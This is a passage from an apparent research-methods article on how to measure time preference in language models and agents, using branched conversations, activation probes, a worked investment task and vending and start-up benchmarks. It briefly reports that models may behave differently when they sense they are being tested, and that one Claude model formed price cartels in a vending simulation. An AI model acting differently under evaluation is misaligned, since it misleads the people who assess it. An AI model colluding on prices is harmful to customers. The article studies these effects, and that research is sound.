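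That probability also makes it easier to calculate how many conversations a study needs. Suppose the researcher asks one question per conversation and wants to detect a difference between 50% later choices in one arm and 60% in the other. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the study's power). Each arm then needs approximately

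n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.5)² = 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researcher should plan for about 390 independent conversations per arm.

Asking ten questions in separate branches of each conversation reduces this number, but not to 39, because answers that share a context tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the design effect, the factor by which the required number of answers grows, is

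1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them carry only as much information as 2.7 independent answers, and each arm needs about 145 conversations. Asking more questions would help very little, because even an unlimited number would still require about 117 conversations per arm. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a small pilot study should replace it with a measured value.

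Larger shifts are easier to detect. If the model's choices are as noisy as in the earlier calculation for the marshmallow experiment (μ = 0.25), doubling k from 0.010 to 0.020 reduces the share of answers choosing $65 in 30 days over $50 now from 50% to about 30%. Detecting this drop takes about 93 independent answers per arm, or 35 conversations with ten questions each.

The conversations need to be independent, because a thousand branches from one conversation can give a very precise estimate of k for that conversation but don't show what k is in others. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models using a single coding session, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the positions where they asked their questions. Resampling positions can't show how much the results would differ with another session, although they also followed a smaller set of models through all 57 of their sessions.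 In a study of time preference, the researcher should resample whole conversations. The conversations in *The Assistant Axis* are not fully independent, because each subject area had only five invented users. At turn 0, the context is the same in every conversation, so one precise measurement is enough.

The researcher should also choose the most important comparison before collecting data. Eight independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

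### Measurements inside open models

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also use branches to test its activations. They would first train a linear probe on activations from just before the model's reply, in an empty context, to predict whether the model will choose the later payment. They would then apply this fixed probe to branches at turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and train a new probe at each of those turns.

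| Fixed probe at turn 20 | New probe at turn 20 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts choices well | Predicts choices well | The model still encodes the choice in much the same way |
| Predicts choices badly | Predicts choices well | The encoding has changed |
| Predicts choices badly | Predicts choices badly | A linear probe can't read the choice at this layer and token |

Even in the first case, the probe's average reading can be misleading if the conversation has shifted all of its readings by the same amount. The margin score avoids this problem.

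The probe could also predict the model's choices from the size of the later payment alone if it is trained on a wide range of amounts, because a model is more likely to wait for $200 than for $55. The researcher should therefore compare different choices about the same amounts, which is possible near the indifference point because some conversations will lead to one choice and some to the other. All the branches from one conversation should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe could identify the conversation instead of the choice.

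Steering can also test whether the encoding has changed. Suppose adding a vector at turn 1 lowers the later amount that the model treats as equal to $50 now from $65 to $58, and that by turn 20 this amount is $80 without steering. If the encoding is stable, adding the same vector at turn 20 should lower the $80. If it raises the amount instead, the vector's effect has reversed, as happened with factuality after the conversation about chakras. The researcher should also try subtracting the vector and adding random vectors of the same length.

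Rios-Sialer and colleagues added their vector at every token of the text. Doing this in a conversation could spoil the comparison, because it would change a few dozen tokens at turn 1 but thousands at turn 20. Adding the vector only at the tokens of the test question keeps the total amount added the same at both turns.

### Test awareness, hypothetical money and simulated users

A choice between $50 now and $65 in 30 days stands out in the middle of a conversation about software. The model may treat it as a test, and earlier turns could make this more or less likely. If the model is more aware of being tested at turn 20 than at turn 1, any resulting change in its answers might look like a change in patience.

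Some evidence suggests that mentioning evaluation can matter, but it is hard to interpret. In the exchange that partly restored Gemma's representation of facts about chakras, the user's message began by saying that the model had been undergoing evaluation. The same exchange also included a request for criticism and the criticism itself, so any of the three could have caused the change.

A researcher can make the test less obvious by presenting it as a request for advice and varying the names and amounts. Ding and colleagues introduced their questions by asking the model to put the coding task aside for a moment. This makes the change of subject seem less strange but could weaken the conversation's influence, so it makes sense to use it in only half of the branches.

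The researcher could also measure the effect of awareness of being tested by stating in some branches that the question is part of a test. If the indifference point stays at $80, awareness probably has little effect on it. If it falls to $65, the result without the statement is much harder to trust. The researcher could also ask the model in a separate branch whether it is being tested, although its answer may not reveal what influenced its choice.

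Relying on choices about hypothetical money is a harder problem to fix. Branching the conversation makes it worse in one respect, because the model's choices in a discarded copy can't affect the rest of the conversation. Asking about other delayed benefits, such as time saved or repairs avoided, would at least show whether a result is limited to money. But testing whether the model acts on the preference it expresses requires choices that have consequences within a task.

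Researchers often have one model play the user because this is cheap and lets them produce hundreds of conversations, but the simulated user can also change during a conversation. The simulated customers in the study by Dongre and colleagues departed from their goals. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier research in which Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. If a simulated user becomes more agitated as the outage continues, the tested model may be responding to that agitation rather than to the length of the conversation.

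Fixed user messages prevent such changes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the messages for their practical conversations from PRISM, a collection of real exchanges between people and language models, and gave the same ones to every model. They ran each dialogue in two orders to check that the results weren't due to the order. But a fixed message can't respond to what the model has just said, so a conversation about a single problem may soon stop making sense.

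Real conversations avoid both problems. The 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues used came from 29 volunteers and ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages. But the researcher can't decide which sessions will be urgent, and people dealing with an outage may differ from other users in many ways. A practical compromise would be to run the main experiment with fixed messages, repeat it with users simulated by two or three different models, and check whether k changes in the same direction in a smaller number of conversations with people.

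## How could time preference be measured while an agent carries out a task?

A coding agent that advises a user to wait 30 days for $65 may still patch billing software each time rather than rebuild it, because a rebuild uses steps the agent could spend on other work. Research on other preferences suggests that a model's choices in a test can differ from its choices in a task. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of how much weight they put on their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success.

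None of those preferences concerned time, but the result is a good reason to measure patience in the kind of work where it matters.

### Building the trade-off into the work

The task must let the agent give something up now for a gain later in the same task, and the result must affect what the agent can do next. In software, a researcher could give the agent a series of faults to fix in the billing program and a fixed number of actions. A patch might take three actions, while a rebuild takes eight extra actions and cuts every later repair to one. The rebuild saves actions if at least five more faults follow. An agent that always patches may run out of actions with faults still open.

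An agent running a simulated shop has to choose between buying stock and keeping cash. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Goods take three days to reach the warehouse, and moving them from there into the machines costs 35 yuan per machine visited. The agent gets its money back only as the goods sell, but if it keeps its cash, its machines stay empty.

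In a research task, an agent chooses between searching further and answering now. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related difference between agents in a simulated environment with unclear rules. GPT-5 mini spent many of its early steps examining its surroundings, while Qwen3 mostly acted at once and used up most of its energy early. Qwen3 may have been impatient, or it may have underestimated how much it had to learn. A series of questions about the same documents would measure time preference better, because the agent could spend a few steps building an index that speeds up every later search by a known amount.

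A task can also seem to test patience when it involves no delay. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer larger rewards but also penalties that make them worse on average. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models identified the better decks earlier than people did. But the task measures learning rather than time preference, because any penalty comes with the card that causes it, so even a player who cared only about the next card should choose the better decks.

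### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs a simulated workshop for 20 steps. The workshop produces 2 units per step at first. At each step, the agent may invest 1 unit to raise the output of every later step by 0.2. It can invest only once per step and always has enough units to do so, so investing now never prevents it from investing later. Each investment adds the same 0.2, so its value doesn't depend on how many the agent has already made.

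A payment made with n steps still to come brings in 0.2n units, which is more than it costs only if n is at least 6 (at 5, the agent breaks even). The best policy is therefore to pay at steps 1 to 14 and then stop, so the agent is correct to switch to short-term gains after step 14.

Now suppose the agent has a discount factor of β per step. A payment is then worth

0.2·(β + β² + … + βⁿ) = 0.2·β(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)

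If β is 0.9, this comes to 0.94 with 7 later steps and 1.03 with 8, so the agent pays only up to step 12. A researcher can also work backwards from the last payment:

| Last step at which the agent pays | Implied discount factor per step |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.948 to 1 |
| 13 | 0.916 to 0.948 |
| 12 | 0.894 to 0.916 |
| 11 | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.869 to 0.879 |
| never pays | below 0.838 |

Existing methods of estimating patience lead to opposite predictions here. If each step counts as a day, Qwen3-4B's rate on the 27-item questionnaire gives a β of about 0.998, and an agent with that β would pay until step 14. In the job-search experiment, the average β for other models was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, and agents with those values would never pay. A researcher who expects values that low should use a larger gain. With a gain of 1 unit per later step, for example, an agent pays early in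 the task if its β is above about 0.5.

The final score is almost useless for estimating β. The best policy produces 61 units in total, while an agent with a β of 0.9 stops paying too soon and produces 60.4. But another agent might lose count of the steps and pay for too long, until step 17, and it would also produce exactly 60.4.

The individual choices contain much more information. The marshmallow runs of Bogdanov and colleagues ended when the agent claimed its reward, so analyzing them required a hazard model. The workshop agent makes a choice at all 20 steps. Suppose it pays at every step up to 12 except step 10, and never again. The best policy would also have paid at steps 10, 13 and 14, for net gains of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 units. Skipping step 10 forgoes the largest gain but is the weakest evidence of impatience, because the agent went on to pay at steps 11 and 12, when paying was worth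 less.

Some agents will have no clear switching point. Cook and colleagues estimated a discount factor in their job-search experiment only if the choices passed three checks. A model with a switching point had to fit better than one with a constant chance of accepting, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The change had to go in the right direction, and the error rate on each side of the switching point had to be below 50%. The workshop agent with the lapse at step 10 would pass all three checks.

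### Estimating patience early and late

One switching point can't show whether β changed during the task. An agent with a β of 0.9 and one with a β of 1 both pay at every step up to step 12, so their early choices are identical. The researcher therefore has to vary the price to find the highest one the agent accepts at each step. The researcher could randomize the price at each step across many runs, or create several branches from the same step and offer a different price in each.

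| Agent | Highest price at step 5 | At step 10 | At step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| No discounting, but looks only 7 steps ahead | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

Suppose the agent will pay up to 1.43 units at step 5 and up to 0.74 at step 15. The most it will pay has fallen by almost half, but its β is 0.9 at both steps. If it will instead pay only up to 0.54 at step 15, its β has fallen to 0.8, and the agent has become less patient.

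This comparison gets harder towards the end of the task. At step 18, an agent with a β of 1 would accept a price of up to 0.40, and one with a β of 0.9 up to 0.34, so a little noise could hide the difference. A longer task avoids this problem. If it lasts 50 steps and each payment raises output for only the next 10, a payment has the same value at every step from 1 to 40, so an agent with a fixed β should accept the same prices throughout those steps.

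### Impatience or poor planning?

An agent that looks only four steps ahead counts at most 0.8 units of gain, so it never pays a price of 1, even if it doesn't discount. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, however far ahead an agent looks, there is a task in which every reward lies just beyond that point and the agent earns nothing.

Testing different prices can help separate the two explanations. At step 5, the highest price accepted by the agent that looks seven steps ahead is almost the same as that of an agent with a β of 0.9. At step 10, the first agent's limit is still 1.40, while the discounting agent's has fallen to 1.17.

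Abels and colleagues estimate planning and discounting together. In their model, the value of an action is the immediate change it makes plus a discount factor times the value of the situation it leads to. Another parameter, ω, is the probability that the agent considers only the immediate change. The model also allows for noisy choices, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random lapses. In the workshop, an agent with an ω of 0.3 would refuse about 30% of payments even at step 1, when paying is clearly worthwhile. An impatient agent's refusals would depend on the price and the number of steps left. The method can't distinguish an agent that never looks beyond the current step from one with a discount factor of zero, because they behave the same way.

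The researcher should therefore show some agents the computed payoffs. At step 13, the program could show that spending 1 unit now adds 0.2 at each of 7 later steps, or 1.4 in total. An agent that had failed to add up the gains should now spend the unit. An agent with a β of 0.9 should still refuse, because it values those gains at only 0.94. But showing the total may lead agents to ignore when the gains arrive, so another group should see the seven separate gains without the total.

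The method also needs a test on agents whose discount factor is known. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes an endless game in which agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others, with stated discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more when the factor was higher. In the workshop, a researcher could tell the agent to value each step's output at 90% of the previous step's. If the estimated β is 0.7, either the method is biased or the agent can't apply the instruction. Estimates for agents without the instruction would then be hard to trust.

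### What to vary

To find out what shifts the estimate, the researcher can change one feature of the workshop at a time, keeping the value of paying constant wherever possible.

| Feature | Comparison | What a fixed time preference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 20 or 40 | A fully patient agent stops after step 14 or step 34 |
| Notice of remaining steps | At every step or only at the start | No change, if the agent keeps count |
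| Context | Full, summarised or cleared | No change, if the rules and current state remain |
| Setback | A one-off loss of output or none | No change |
| Other agents | Alone or beside an agent that never pays | No change |
| Stated calendar | Numbered steps, or steps that each last a day or a year | Earlier stopping with years, if the agent discounts calendar time |

The notices matter because an agent that has lost count of the steps can look patient. If it always believes that ten steps remain, it will keep paying up to step 20 and finish with 58 units, fewer than an agent with a β of 0.9 would have.

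Summarising the context could affect an agent's patience by leaving out the rules or its plan to pay until step 14, or by removing earlier remarks that were influencing it. At step 10, the researcher could copy the run into three versions: one with the full context, one with a summary instead, and one with only the rules, the step number and the current output. If the agent pays less with the summary than in the other two versions, the summary has probably lost something important. If it pays less only with the full context, something in the history is responsible. The researcher could also compare summaries with and without the agent's plan, since many agents write their own notes. In AutoVend, for instance, the agent has a notebook that is kept when the program shortens the conversation.

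An agent may fail late in a task for reasons other than a long context. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested agents on running a single vending machine. Their performance often deteriorated over long runs, but the declines did not clearly coincide with the context filling up.

Setbacks need to be chosen carefully because they can change what the agent reasonably believes. If one payment has no effect, the agent may conclude that 30% of payments fail. The expected gain then falls to 0.14 per later step, so paying is worthwhile only with at least 8 steps left, which is also the switching point for a β of 0.9. A better setback is a power cut that the program describes as a single event with no effect on future payments.

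Other agents can affect both an agent's beliefs and its incentives. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a simulated supply chain in which replacing one upstream agent with a more capable one lowered costs at that position but raised total costs. This pattern disappeared when the agents shared information, so some of the apparently short-sighted behaviour came from a lack of information. The researcher should therefore first measure patience in an agent working alone.

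When the versions of a task differ in how much calendar time each step takes, the prediction depends on whether the agent discounts by time or by number of steps. At an exponential rate of 0.0025 a day, the discount factor per step, β, is 0.998 if a step lasts a day and 0.40 if it lasts a year. An agent that applied this rate would pay until step 14 if steps lasted a day and would never pay if they lasted a year. An agent that only counted steps would behave the same way in both versions.

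### Do existing benchmarks record enough?

Several benchmarks already make agents spend now and earn later over thousands of actions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a vending machine for a simulated year and are scored on their average final balance across five runs, according to Epoch AI. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached just over $8,000 from a starting balance of $500. By July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

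These balances are almost useless for measuring time preference, because an agent can also earn more by negotiating better or choosing better products. A low balance may even come from restraint. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier Claude models but also formed fewer price cartels.

A daily record of the agent's purchases would be more useful, but agents often have good reasons to keep cash that have nothing to do with patience. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a software start-up for 500 days, beginning with $1 million and no customers. Spending on research and advertising brings in money later, and a negative balance ends the run. Claude Opus 4.7 began to cut spending and preserve cash fairly early, which might reflect impatience or a sensible effort to avoid bankruptcy.

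Chen and colleagues have released every action their agents took, which gives researchers more information than a leaderboard would. But the agents didn't know how much an advertising campaign would earn, so an agent could have refused to pay for one because it expected a low return rather than because it was impatient. A researcher could calculate the true return from the simulator's rules, but not the return the agent expected.

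Scoring rules also change what an agent should do near the end of a task. CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 count only money, so an agent should stop buying anything that won't pay off in time. AutoVend also counts unexpired stock at its purchase price, so the agent has much less reason to stop buying. A researcher who used the same test on all three to check whether agents are short-sighted near the end would misinterpret the results from at least one.

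In 13 of AutoVend's 15 runs, daily asset growth was lower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. Shi and colleagues can't attribute the drop to the agents' decisions, because weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so it isn't clear evidence of a shift in time preference. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs, gross profit rose, but higher warehouse and visit costs cancelled out most of the gain.

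Buying inventory isn't good evidence of patience either. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks and ordered another 80. It gave up cash for a possible later sale, as a patient agent would, but it had probably just failed to adjust a standard order.

An agent that can buy profitable stock also has a reason to value money now over money later. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only model to beat AutoVend's simple rule-based program, turned 40,000 yuan into an average of 309,350 in 180 days, or about 1.1% growth a day. An agent that can earn 1.1% a day on extra cash should prefer 100 yuan today to 101 tomorrow, even if it has no time preference.

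So none of these benchmarks seems sufficient on its own to recover a discount factor. Researchers could add the missing choices without building a new simulator. At set points in AutoVend, they could offer the agent a second account, separate from the business, that pays a stated amount into the final score. If the agent can't move money between the account and the shop, neither bankruptcy nor the return on stock should affect its choice between a deposit now and a larger one spread over later days.

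### Runs, histories and goals

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. CEO-Bench and AutoVend used three runs per model, and Vending-Bench 2 used five. Cook and colleagues' estimates of β typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for the same model and wording. If estimates from repeated runs of a task had a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two conditions with the usual 80% power would take about 98 runs per condition. Judging by AutoVend's figures for growth per dollar, a run with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240, so each condition would cost nearly $24,000. The workshop needs only 20 short answers per run, so it makes more sense to start there and use the long benchmarks to check a few important results.

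A small number of runs can also mislead because early choices tend to persist. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two partners to give work to in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, most agents settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with that partner, which was sometimes the worse one. If half of all runs settled on each partner, three runs would all settle on the same one 25% of the time. The repetition parameter in Abels and colleagues' model is useful because an agent that happens to pay at the first few steps of the workshop might likewise keep paying just because it had paid before.

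Different early choices also put agents in different situations. By day 100, one shop may have full shelves and another may be nearly bankrupt, so the same purchase wouldn't indicate the same time preference in both. The workshop limits this problem because earlier payments don't change the value of the next one, but the agents' contexts still differ. A researcher could control for that by giving all agents the same record of the first ten steps and letting them make their own choices from step 11 on, although they would then be continuing from choices they hadn't made.

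The hardest problem is that an agent may not treat the units as something to pursue. If the prompt is to maximise total output over 20 steps, the correct β is 1, and stopping after step 12 is a failure to follow the instruction rather than a preference. If the prompt is only to run the workshop well, the agent has more freedom, but it may stop early because it guesses that the owner needs output soon. Researchers should run both versions. A β close to 1 with the explicit instruction and 0.9 without it would suggest that the agent can plan over the whole task but gives later output less weight when it isn't told how to value delay.
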